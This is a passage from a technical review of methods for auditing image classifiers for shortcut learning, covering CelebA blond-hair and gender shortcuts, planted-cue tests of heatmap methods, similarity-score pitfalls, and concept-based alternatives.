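A median over the whole test set can hide a cue that matters in only some photographs. In August 2026, Achara, Manickam and colleagues therefore extended OSCAR in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* to calculate its correlations for each photograph. One correlation measures the audited model's agreement with the gender model, given the reference model, and the other measures the audited model's agreement with the reference model, given the gender model. Each correlation has its own map of regional contributions, and the researchers keep only the positive values.

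They then look for patterns that recur across the photographs. They prefer non-negative matrix factorisation, which represents each photograph's pair of maps as a mixture of a few basic patterns (eight in the main experiments). They call these patterns shortcut groups, which are different from the four groups of blond and non-blond men and women.

The CelebA classifiers in this study were trained on 10,000 images, with 500 discordant images per group and a phi of −0.8. The accuracy gap between their best and worst groups was 28 percentage points for a ResNet-50 and 24 for a vision transformer, compared with 5 and 7 for the reference models. The heatmaps came from versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, on a grid of 56 by 56 regions.

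For CelebA, contributions to agreement with the reference model were concentrated at the hair, and those to agreement with the gender model were lower down. In 2025, Achara and colleagues described the highlighted area as the lower part of the face, but according to the 2026 study, the lowest regions mostly contain clothing or background. Clothing could be a sign of gender too, or these regions may contribute because both models rank them low, like the background in the five-region example.

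Achara and colleagues examined this possibility by separating regions that both models ranked higher than expected from those that both ranked lower. The higher-ranked regions formed recognisable faces, while the lower-ranked ones were generally more diffuse or lay along the borders. The researchers still kept both in their main maps, and they warn that a positive contribution does not prove that a region caused the prediction.

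The study checked its Waterbirds maps against outlines of the birds. The birds covered 13.4% of the picture on average, but in every pattern more than half of the strongest task regions lay on the bird, while the strongest shortcut regions lay mostly in the background. The study has no similar check for CelebA, although CelebAMask-HQ provides outlines of the hair.

### Which errors do the patterns find?

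To see whether the patterns could direct an auditor to likely errors, the researchers divided the test photographs into halves. They used one half to estimate how often the classifier was wrong on photographs that showed each pattern. They then ranked the other half by expected error and inspected the top 20%, where a random choice would find 20% of the errors. The table gives the share of CelebA errors found, along with the results of simpler rankings:

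| Ranking | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% | 20% |
| High agreement with the gender model | 36.5% | 35.0% |
| Patterns in the audited model's heatmaps alone | 33.7% | 57.4% |
| Patterns in both contribution maps | 63.5% | 59.3% |
| Low agreement with the reference model | 64.8% | 63.5% |

The patterns do concentrate the errors. The vision transformer misclassified about 64 of the 500 photographs in a half, and an auditor would find about 41 of them by inspecting 100 photographs. In one pattern, nine of the ten most typical photographs were misclassified, and most of the ten showed blond men. The researchers chose to show that pattern because its error rate was among the highest, so it isn't representative.

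Heatmap agreement with the gender model should indicate the shortcut, but it predicted errors much less well than heatmap disagreement with the reference model. This may be because the reference model is right about most photographs, so when the audited model gives a different answer, it is usually wrong. The two models' heatmaps are then for opposite answers and are likely to differ. An auditor could find the same photographs by comparing the two models' answers, without making any heatmaps. The study doesn't include this comparison, so we don't know whether the heatmaps add anything.

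The parts of the maps that the researchers had discarded support the same conclusion. Patterns made only from negative contributions, where the models' leftover ranks disagree, found 66.1% of the errors for the vision transformer and 62.5% for the ResNet-50, both slightly better than the results from positive contributions.

The results depended little on chance variation in the reference model. When the researchers retrained the reference model but kept the audited model the same, the share of errors found changed from 68.1% to 65.4% for a vision transformer and from 59.1% to 60.1% for a ResNet-50. However, all the retrained models learned from the same imperfectly balanced photographs, so the retraining doesn't test how the remaining bias affects the results.

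### Masking and suppressing the regions

Next, Achara and colleagues covered parts of the photographs. They divided each one into 256 cells and hid the 32 that contributed most to agreement with the gender model (shortcut cells), the 32 that contributed most to agreement with the reference model (task cells), or 32 random cells outside the shortcut areas. The table shows the effect on accuracy and on the gap in percentage points between the best and worst groups, using the maps of the recurring patterns:

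| Hidden cells | ResNet-50, gap | ResNet-50, accuracy | Vision transformer, gap | Vision transformer, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 86.9% | 23.7 | 87.2% |
| Shortcut | 28.8 | 86.2% | 28.1 | 86.4% |
| Random | 38.5 | 84.5% | 32.5 | 85.4% |
| Task | 69.8 | 76.4% | 74.4 | 74.7% |

Hiding the shortcut cells slightly widened the error gap on CelebA, whereas it should have narrowed the gap if those cells contained the cue behind the unequal errors. The network may have used the same information from elsewhere in the picture, since nearly every part of a face gives some sign of gender and the mask covered only an eighth of the picture. The mask also makes the photograph look unlike anything in the training set. Random masks did more harm, but they could cover hair, so this doesn't show that the shortcut cells were unimportant.

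Hiding the task cells had a large effect, which confirms that the network depends on the hair. The wider gap might mean that the network used gender instead when the hair was hidden. Or it might mean that the network classified most people as "not blond" once their blond hair was hidden, whatever their gender. Telling these explanations apart would require the accuracy of each of the four groups.

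Suppressing features inside the network worked better. The researchers scaled features by factors between 0 and 2, reducing those in shortcut regions and amplifying those in task regions. This narrowed the CelebA gap by 7.7 percentage points for the ResNet-50 and 4.0 for the vision transformer, and slightly improved overall accuracy. The results varied considerably between retrained models, with standard deviations of 5.0 and 4.4 points. Suppression with randomly rearranged shortcut maps changed the gap by 1.4 points or less, so the location of the suppression probably mattered.

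These gains are far smaller than the 54 points by which the 2025 method raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy. The two tests used different networks, heatmaps and accuracy measures, and the ResNet-50 had much more bias to correct. Unlike the later method, the 2025 method can also reverse a region's evidence and uses labelled photographs to choose its strength. Much of its gain may have come from those two advantages.

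The researchers also repeated the suppression, recalculating the maps each time. After the first round, the ResNet-50's average agreement with the gender model was −0.30, but its gap was still about 20 percentage points. After five rounds, the agreement was −0.40 and the gap about 16 points, still three times the reference model's. A classifier can therefore correlate negatively with the gender model and still treat the groups unequally.

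## How often do heatmaps miss a planted shortcut or raise a false alarm?

When a heatmap of a CelebA classifier conflicts with other evidence, it is hard to tell which is wrong, because nobody knows exactly which features the network uses. Researchers can avoid this by planting an artificial cue, such as a hospital tag in the corner of one class's X-rays. They can then add the tag to test images to see whether the network uses it. If it does, a correct heatmap should highlight the tag.

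Without a planted cue, people tend to judge a heatmap by whether it highlights what they would have looked at themselves, which *AttributionLab* (2023) describes as confirmation bias. If the network relies on something else, a heatmap that highlights the expected object looks right even though it is wrong.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues planted their tag, stripes or blurred background in three sets of images: hand X-rays in five age classes, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They used the spurious score to confirm which networks were shortcut models and which were normal. They trained five networks of each kind from different random starts and averaged the results.

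The study tested four heatmap methods: the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation also calculates a gradient, but discards negative values at each step back through the network. The study did not test Grad-CAM, which most of the CelebA studies used.

Each measure in the study is the similarity between two maps:

| Measure | Heatmap | Compared with | A good method scores |
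|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | Shortcut model, image with the cue | A map that marks only the cue | High |
| Unknown cue | Shortcut model, image without the cue | Normal model, same image | Low |
| False alarm, two models | Normal model, image with the cue | Shortcut model, same image | Low |
| False alarm, cue map | Normal model, image with the cue | A map that marks only the cue | Low |

The unknown-cue measure represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look only at images without it. If the two models' heatmaps look alike on those images, nothing will alert the auditor to the shortcut.

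Adebayo and colleagues calculated similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. They describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The results for the tag were:

| Images | Measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
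|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | Unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| | False alarm, two models | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| | False alarm, cue map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Known cue | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| | Unknown cue | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| | False alarm, two models | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| | False alarm, cue map | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
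| Dogs | Known cue | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| | Unknown cue | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| | False alarm, two models | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| | False alarm, cue map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

When the tag was in the picture and the network used it, the heatmaps usually marked it. The stripes gave similar results. The known-cue scores for the blurred background were low, at 0.13 to 0.21 for hands, 0.13 to 0.31 for knees and 0.29 to 0.35 for dogs. Even an auditor who suspected the blur and chose the right images would have found little sign of it in the heatmaps.

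However, the size of the failure on blur is uncertain. Another table in the paper's appendix gives scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur in the hand X-rays, on what appears to be the same measure under a different name. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

### Why did normal models seem to use the tag?

The heatmaps of normal models also resembled the map that marked only the tag. In the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.46 to 0.61, compared with 0.65 to 0.81 for models that used the tag. In the dog photographs, the two kinds of model were almost impossible to tell apart by this measure. With the input gradient, the normal models even scored higher than the shortcut models (0.76 versus 0.71).

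Some of this may be a real response to the tag, since a normal model could have a spurious score of up to 0.1. But the tag also has sharp edges, and some heatmap methods respond to edges regardless of how the network uses them. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that maps from methods like guided backpropagation depend very little on the network's later layers, where it combines features into an answer. Guided backpropagation had the highest known-cue scores, but also the highest false-alarm scores.

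Using SSIM may have added to the false alarms. A map that marks only a small tag is black almost everywhere, so any heatmap with large dark areas will resemble it to some degree. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half of the heatmap's weight fell on the tag. Region share would have measured that fraction more directly.

A single heatmap that highlights a tag is weak evidence that the network relies on the tag. An auditor would also need a heatmap of the same image from a model that ignores the tag, and the two heatmaps might differ only slightly.

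### How different are the heatmaps of two normal models?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of images without the tag do not reveal a shortcut. Their unknown-cue scores support this for guided backpropagation, which gave similar maps for shortcut and normal models. But the other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39 on the hand X-rays, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the shortcut had apparently changed those maps.

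But two normal models that start from different random weights also produce different heatmaps. If such a pair scored 0.9, a score of 0.37 between a shortcut model and a normal one would be a clear warning. If the pair also scored 0.37, the auditor could not use the score to tell a shortcut model from a normal one. Adebayo and colleagues compared their scores with those of random images, which are close to 0, but not with those of two normal models. They could have done so, because they had trained five normal models for each condition.

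In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) trained two InceptionV3 networks separately on each of two chest X-ray tasks and compared their heatmaps by structural similarity (SSIM). SmoothGrad scored 0.18 for collapsed lungs and 0.27 for pneumonia. The input gradient and Integrated Gradients stayed below 0.5 on both tasks. XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of pixels, produced much more similar heatmaps, with scores of 0.64 and 0.84.

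Adebayo and colleagues' scores of 0.35 to 0.39 could therefore be normal variation between networks. SmoothGrad heatmaps from their shortcut and normal models were even more alike than those from Arun and colleagues' pairs of normal models. But the two studies used different images and networks, so this only shows that comparing normal models with each other could have changed Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion.

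The figure also can't be taken from another task. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart traces, SmoothGrad was the most consistent method across random starts, with an average correlation of 0.82, and guided Grad-CAM was the least, at 0.29. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared networks trained to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, on different portions of the same data. For two of the four network types, the median correlations between heatmaps were generally between 0 and 0.25.

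Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, built the comparison with normal models into their test. They trained 12 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, changing only the random start. They then measured how far a suspect network's heatmap *z* was from the 12 normal heatmaps *z*ᵢ, relative to the distances among the normal ones:

anomaly score = average of *d*(*z*, *z*ᵢ) / average of *d*(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) over all pairs of normal models

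The distance *d* comes from a network whose comparisons of images agree fairly well with people's. A score of 1 means the suspect differs from the normal models as much as they differ from one another. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 ordinary photographs and flagged the suspect if its average was higher than every normal model's. We would expect this rule to flag about one normal model in 13 by chance.

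In four of the suspect networks, the planted cue was the correct class's number, printed in the bottom right corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the training images. The 50 test photographs had no number, so this was a test with an unknown cue. In a second test, the researchers mixed 40 images with a number and 40 without. The last column gives the probability that a random image with a number had a higher anomaly score than a random one without, where guessing would give 50%.

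| Heatmap method | Shortcut models flagged | Image with a number scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 4 of 4 | 42% to 85% |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 of 4 | 69% to 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 1 of 4 | 53% to 55% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1 of 4 | 51% to 70% |

Integrated Gradients flagged every shortcut model, including the one trained with numbers on only a tenth of the images. A shortcut can therefore change heatmaps more than a new random initialization does, even on images without the cue. This result is more favorable to heatmaps than the conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues, but a high anomaly score doesn't show what is wrong with the network, so an auditor would still have to find the cue.

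Grad-CAM did much worse, flagging only one of the four models. Its maps were no more unusual for images with a number than for images without one. Denain and Steinhardt meant their tests to be easy, since the normal models were nearly identical apart from their random starts. They regard failure as strong evidence against a method and success as only weak evidence for it.

### Can software find what people overlook?

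In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) responded to Adebayo and colleagues by replacing the human auditor with a second classifier. This classifier takes one heatmap and predicts whether it came from a shortcut model or a normal one.

For each planted cue, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal models to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. The cues were a small square, a stripe and random noise over the whole picture. They trained the second classifier on heatmaps from 70 models of each kind and tested it on heatmaps from the other 30. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy in this test. A score of 50% means that the heatmaps did not help it tell the two kinds of model apart.

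The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier is as good as possible, its average loss, measured in bits, is:

loss = 1 − *D*(heatmaps of shortcut models, heatmaps of normal models)

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different the two sets of heatmaps are. It is 0 if nothing distinguishes them and 1 if they never overlap. The classifier was not good enough for this equation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

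The table gives the results for Integrated Gradients on two image datasets, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (solid objects in a coloured room). "Unrelated images" had no cue and belonged to classes that never had the cue in training.

| Planted cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
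| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

The heatmaps contained information about the shortcut, even where a person would see no sign of it. On 3dshapes, the second classifier was almost always right about unrelated images. On dSprites, the 72% to 83% range is partly due to easier images that did contain the cue.

This doesn't quite refute Adebayo and colleagues, because the second classifier was trained on 70 models with exactly the same shortcut, so the cue wasn't unknown. Cardozo and colleagues don't report training it on one cue and testing it on another. An auditor who could train 70 shortcut models would already know which shortcut to look for. The classifier may also have picked up side effects of training on altered images that have little to do with how the network uses the cue.

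Cardozo and colleagues have a stronger objection to the similarity scores themselves. They invented an ideal heatmap method, which marked the stripe whenever a shortcut model should use it and the shape otherwise, and a useless one, which produced only random noise. The second classifier distinguished the two methods easily, with accuracies of 82.3% and 51.2%. The SSIM measures barely did:

| Invented method | Known cue | Unknown cue | False alarm, two models |
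|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Random noise | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

These figures are puzzling, because Adebayo and colleagues found that two random images have an SSIM below 0.00023. The likely reason is a difference in scaling. For two maps with means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance σ₁₂, the formula is:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + *C*₁)(2σ₁₂ + *C*₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + *C*₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + *C*₂)]

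*C*₁ and *C*₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. For images with values from 0 to 1, *C*₂ is usually 0.0009. Suppose two unrelated maps both have a mean of 0, so that the formula reduces to *C*₂/(σ₁² + σ₂² + *C*₂). If their standard deviations are both 0.3, the SSIM is 0.005. If they are both 0.001, it is 0.998, because *C*₂ is much larger than the variances. Faint heatmaps can therefore get an SSIM near 1 even when they are unrelated, and an SSIM of 0.5 in one study may not mean the same as 0.5 in another.

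### Making the network depend on the cue

The known-cue measure assumes that a correct heatmap marks only the tag. A high spurious score shows that adding the tag can change the answer, but the network may also use the bones in the hand, and a heatmap that showed both would be correct. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem in an earlier test with birds and dogs on misleading backgrounds. A network trained on those pictures could reach high accuracy from either the animal or the background alone, so it was wrong to assume that only the background mattered.

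Zhou and colleagues made the original labels unreliable so that a network needed a planted cue to reach high accuracy. They took photographs of two bird species and kept each label with probability *r*, switching it otherwise. A network that used only the birds could then expect an accuracy of at most *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is larger. With *r* = 0.5, that is no better than guessing. The team then added the cue to every picture in one of the two relabeled classes.

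They trained 100 networks in this way, with five kinds of cue: a watermark, blur, pixel noise, a brightness change and a hue shift. Seventy exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, the region share of the area with the cue should have been close to 1. They tested the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution by hiding different combinations of regions.

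None of the five methods consistently came close. SHAP did best, with an average region share of 0.69 where the cue covered 40% of the picture and an uninformative heatmap would score 0.40. SHAP's success also depended strongly on the type of cue, so an auditor could not know in advance whether to trust it.

The methods often did better when a watermark was present than when it was absent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and gives the other answer by default when there is none. The blank Grad-CAM maps for "no eyeglasses" show the same difficulty. The researchers counted weight on the place where the watermark would have been as correct, so an unfair definition of the right answer does not explain the low scores.

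They also tested networks that could use both the cue and the birds, a situation closer to that of a blond-hair classifier. One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which averages how much accuracy a cue adds on its own and how much it adds when the other evidence is already available. Suppose a network is always right when it has the cue, and at best right with probability *r* when it has only the birds. Guessing gives 0.5, so:

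credit for the cue ≥ ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − *r*)] = ½(1.5 − *r*)

The total credit is 0.5, the improvement from guessing to perfect accuracy. The cue's share of that credit is therefore at least 1.5 − *r*, which is 70% when *r* = 0.8. As *r* rises, the birds become more useful and the cue's share may fall.

Only SHAP on watermarks showed a clear fall of this kind. The input gradient followed the expected range for watermarked pictures but not for unmarked ones. For other cues, the heatmaps did not track the change. So a method that marks a cue when the network uses only that cue may still fail to show how much the network relies on it.

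Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the planned heatmap method before any audit by training a network that must use a known feature and checking whether the method highlights it.

### Chest X-rays and watermarked cats

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They planted a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark area in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive images. The test images had the same proportion of cues, so accuracy rose as the networks relied more on the shortcut and would not have alerted a user to the problem.

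Their main score was the fraction of the cue's pixels that ranked in the heatmap's top 10%, so a random map would score about 0.1. They also checked whether the heatmap changed when they added or removed the cue. To ensure that the cue mattered, they used only images for which adding it reversed the network's answer.

SHAP did best of the methods for ordinary networks. It was extremely good at finding the tag but struggled with the bright lines. Sun and colleagues explain that SHAP divides the picture into patches, and a small tag is more likely to fall entirely inside one. The most balanced results came from Attri-Net, a network that first draws a map for each disease and then bases its diagnosis on the maps. It replaces the classifier, so it can't audit an existing one.

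Guided backpropagation highlighted the cue about as strongly whether or not the training images had contained it, but this is not a clear example of a false alarm. Sun and colleagues treat it as a failure because a network that had never seen the cue should not depend on it. However, they kept only images in which adding the cue reversed the network's answer, so the cue did affect those predictions. A dark area might change the answer by hiding part of the heart.

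A later paper, *Attri-Net* (2024), planted a text tag in X-rays of enlarged hearts and found the text clearly readable in the network's general map for that condition. The text was also faintly visible in the map for edema, a build-up of fluid, although the researchers had not tied the tag to that label. They suggest this happened because the two conditions tend to occur together. A shortcut for one label can apparently spread to a correlated label, much as a necktie cue planted in CelebA may bring other male features with it.

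Readers can try a similar test in *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, an interactive demonstration from Google PAIR published in December 2022. It compares cat-versus-dog classifiers trained with watermarks on 0%, 50% or 100% of the cat pictures. For each test image, it counts how many of the brightest 0.5% of the heatmap's pixels lie in the watermark's corner.

When every training image of a cat had a watermark, most of the heatmaps' brightest pixels lay in that corner. When half of the cat images had one, the heatmaps usually marked the watermark if it made the network mistake a dog for a cat. But few heatmaps marked the empty corner when the network mistook a cat without a watermark for a dog. Google PAIR notes that the missing watermark may not have caused all of these errors, since the network may also have been poor at recognising cats.

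Another network in the demonstration relied on the animal's colour. Its heatmaps highlighted the face and body, as a sound network's might, so a user could have concluded that the network was working properly.

### What do people conclude from the heatmaps?

Most of these tests compare heatmaps by formula, but in practice a person usually has to notice the problem. Adebayo and colleagues therefore asked 200 people to rate whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field.

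The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible misleading cues and gave the other group no warning. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, scores from a concept method (which measures how much an output depends on a named concept, such as a tag), the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings:

| What participants saw | No warning, normal model | No warning, shortcut model | Warning, normal model | Warning, shortcut model |
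|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led participants to reject the shortcut models conclusively, and the median rating for each kind of explanation was 3, the middle of the scale. With a warning, only the concept scores lowered the median to 2.

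The heatmaps still had some use. Unwarned participants who saw them gave the shortcut models a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from those who saw only predictions, and still gave the normal models a median of 4. The heatmaps may have made participants suspicious of the right models, but not confident enough to reject them. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show how large this effect was.

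More surprisingly, the warning made no difference to the medians for heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from their similarity scores that heatmaps can confirm a visible cue if the auditor suspects it, but their participants did not do this reliably even when warned. The false-alarm scores suggest that the tag may also have been bright in the heatmaps of normal models, which would have given participants good reason to hesitate.

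These results look worse than those of the early wolf-and-husky experiment, but noticing snow in the background is easier than deciding whether a classifier is fit for use.

Adebayo and colleagues review earlier studies that had results similar to their own. In a 2020 experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict its answers for new images. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2021 that heatmaps were no more effective than showing people similar training images.

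Experts may also prefer an unreliable method. Arun and colleagues mention a study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation. But guided backpropagation had the highest false-alarm scores in nearly every comparison by Adebayo and colleagues, which makes it a poor choice for detecting shortcuts.

### From hospital tags to faces

A tag is close to an ideal target for a heatmap because it is small, clearly outlined, removable and separate from the proper evidence. Signs of gender are spread across the face and hair, which makes them more like the blur, noise and colour changes in these tests. Heatmaps generally showed those cues less well than tags. A method that misses planted cues of this kind will probably miss some uses of gender too.

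The planted shortcuts were also stronger than most natural ones. The experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Google PAIR suggest that heatmaps are less informative when a network has more than one useful cue, as a blond-hair classifier usually does.

CelebA is an easier case in other ways. An auditor already suspects gender, so tests with an unknown cue underestimate how well heatmaps would work. Every face also shows some signs of gender, so an auditor is unlikely to look only at images without the cue. But some of those signs are absences, such as a chin without a beard, and heatmaps show absences poorly.

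Denain and Steinhardt trained one of their test networks on ImageNet with every face blurred, which changed its behaviour mainly for classes such as harmonicas, where a face often appears beside the object. None of the heatmap methods flagged this network on 50 random photographs. But harmonica pictures that contained faces had a higher anomaly score than ordinary photographs 76% to 87% of the time. The heatmaps had changed only in a small group of images. For a blond-hair classifier, the corresponding group is blond men.

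False alarms are likely to occur on CelebA too. Eyes and lips have strong edges, like the tag, so they may be bright in the heatmaps of a network that uses only hair. We can't infer how often this happens from the false-alarm rates for tags. Estimating it would require a comparison among many reference models, which OSCAR also lacks.

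## What can a heatmap not show, and which other tests can?

Even a perfectly accurate heatmap of a blond-hair classifier can fail to reveal a shortcut, because it shows which part of the image the network used but not which feature in that part. Other tests can identify the feature, but each has weaknesses.

### Two cues in the same place

Consider two small invented networks that share the same two channels. The light-hair channel is 1 wherever the picture shows light hair, and the long-hair channel is 1 wherever it shows part of a long hairstyle. Each network uses only one of them:

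colour network: *z* = (total light hair) − 1

length network: *z* = (total long hair) − 1

| Photograph | Places with hair | Colour network | Length network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with long blond hair | 4 | 3, "blond" | 3, "blond" |
| Woman with long dark hair | 4 | −1, "not blond" | 3, "blond" |
| Man with short blond hair | 2 | 1, "blond" | −1, "not blond" |

For the first photograph, both Grad-CAM maps are 1 at the four hair places and 0 everywhere else, so every score calculated from them is the same, including the hair's region share, which is 1. In the other photographs, each map is either blank or has all its weight on the hair. The length network is wrong about both of these people, yet its region share is 1 whenever its map isn't blank.

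The blank maps don't identify the length network either, because the colour network also produces one for the woman with dark hair. A finer map might show the length network concentrating on the ends of the hair, but all of the map's weight would still fall inside a hair mask. Recolouring the hair in a photograph would distinguish the networks, since only the colour network's prediction would change.

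Another test checks whether a region contains any evidence of gender. In *Mitigating Bias Using Model-Agnostic Data Attribution*, De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens trained a network to predict a face's label from one small square of the picture. The network's confidence shows how much each square reveals about the label. A gender version of this test, applied only to squares of hair, would show whether hair length and style could serve as a shortcut, but not whether the audited model uses them.

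### Naming the cue

A concept activation vector tests a cue by name instead of by place. To test for long hair, an auditor records the activity *a* of one layer for photographs with and without it. The auditor then finds the direction that separates the two sets, as Denton and colleagues did with latent codes, and this is the concept vector *v*. The network's sensitivity to the concept is the rate at which its output *f* changes in that direction:

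sensitivity = ∇*f*(*a*) · *v*

In the invented networks, let *a* be the pair (total light hair, total long hair). The gradient is (1, 0) for the colour network and (0, 1) for the length network. If the vector for long hair is (0, 1), their sensitivities to long hair are 0 and 1, so the test distinguishes two networks that the region share could not.

The result depends on how well the vector isolates the concept. If the long-haired people in the examples are more often blond, the vector may tilt to (0.6, 0.8), and the colour network will score 0.6 for hair length, which it ignores. Delzer and Bender therefore advise taking all the examples from one class, such as blond people. The auditor must also think of the concept in advance.

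Zhang and colleagues developed a method for networks that predict many attributes at once. It checks whether two outputs depend on the same internal features. For each training image, it approximates the output for attribute *i* as a weighted sum of one layer's activity *x*, keeping only the most useful positions:

*Y*ᵢ ≈ *v*ᵢ · *x* + constant

It then compares the weights for two attributes:

relation = *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ / (|*v*ᵢ||*v*ⱼ|)

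The relation is 1 if both outputs respond in the same way to the same features, −1 if they respond in opposite ways, and 0 if they have nothing in common. The researchers labelled 597 pairs of CelebA attributes by the relation they expected, 549 of them as unrelated. The method flags pairs whose relation differs greatly from that of other pairs of the same kind, on the assumption that the network has learned most pairs properly. Lipstick was among the four most biased attributes, although the network's error rate for it was 8.1%, below the average of 11.1%.

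To test the method, the researchers made 40 biased training sets from CelebA. They picked ten pairs of attributes at random and, for each pair, removed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images in which the two labels differed. The networks' measured bias usually fell as the bias in the data weakened, but not in proportion. A small bias between heavy make-up and a pointy nose had a huge effect on the network, while a small bias between Male and an oval face had little effect.

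The method also predicted which combinations of labels the network would get wrong. Accuracy averaged 40.2% on the five combinations it ranked most likely to fail, 33.6 percentage points below the 73.8% on ordinary images. When the researchers chose five combinations from the label counts alone, accuracy fell by only 13.7 points, so examining the network added useful information.

The method has two drawbacks for a blond-hair audit. First, a classifier with only a blond-hair output has no Male output to compare it with. Second, the researchers analysed the first convolutional layer, where they expected features such as edges to differ by position, so two cues in the same place may be harder to separate there.

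### Looking for the cue in the network's mistakes

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for shortcuts using only new photographs with correct hair-colour labels, without gender labels or a list of concepts. For each class, the method cuts the photographs that the network assigns to it into small squares. It then uses non-negative matrix factorisation to represent the network's activity as a mixture of ten patterns, called concepts.

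For each photograph that the network misclassifies, the method calculates how the activity *a* would have to change to reduce the loss *L*. The network itself stays the same:

*a*′ = *a* − *d*∇*L*

Here *d* is the size of the step. Suppose the network fails to label a blond man as blond. His blond hair is already in the picture, so a concept that the step switches on is probably other evidence for blondness that the network didn't find, such as a sign that someone is a woman. If the network has labeled a dark-haired woman as blond, the step should switch the same concept off.

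The bias score is the average of these two effects. Suppose a concept is active in 10% of the blond people the classifier missed before the step and 80% after it. Among people wrongly called blond, it is active in 90% before and 40% after. The score is then ½(0.7 + 0.5) = 0.6, above the researchers' threshold of 0.55.

They applied this to ResNet-50 networks trained on a strongly biased CelebA split and repeated the experiment ten times. It flagged about three concepts per network, but these correlated only weakly with the Male label, averaging 0.16 compared with 0.12 for the other concepts. No concept exceeded 0.4. For one flagged concept, the squares that activated it most strongly showed hair, and the researchers judged that it captured the hair's shape and length rather than its colour.

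This fits the earlier suspicion that the visible area or volume of hair is a hidden cue in CelebA, but the researchers identified it by eye and did not measure hair length. The reasoning behind the score may also fail for some photographs. If a blond man's hair is very short or shaded, the network has little evidence that he is blond, so the step might activate a legitimate hair concept.

Suppressing the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%, while overall accuracy fell only from 95.3% to 94.9%. Suppressing the same number of random concepts gave an average of 45.4% for the worst group, but the results varied so widely (± 17.9 points) that some random choices probably worked just as well. The flagged concepts seem to matter, but most of the shortcut remained. Vitry and colleagues suggest that small squares can't capture a cue like gender, which is spread over the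 whole face.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, map how concepts influence one another inside a vision transformer. They checked these maps by removing the ten concepts with the strongest connections for each of 50 ImageNet classes. In one network, CLIP, this reduced accuracy from 60% to 22%, while removing random concepts did not lower it. Such a map could show whether "long hair" contributes to "blond", but they tested their search for shortcuts on Waterbirds, not on faces.

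### Does the heatmap depend on what the network learned?

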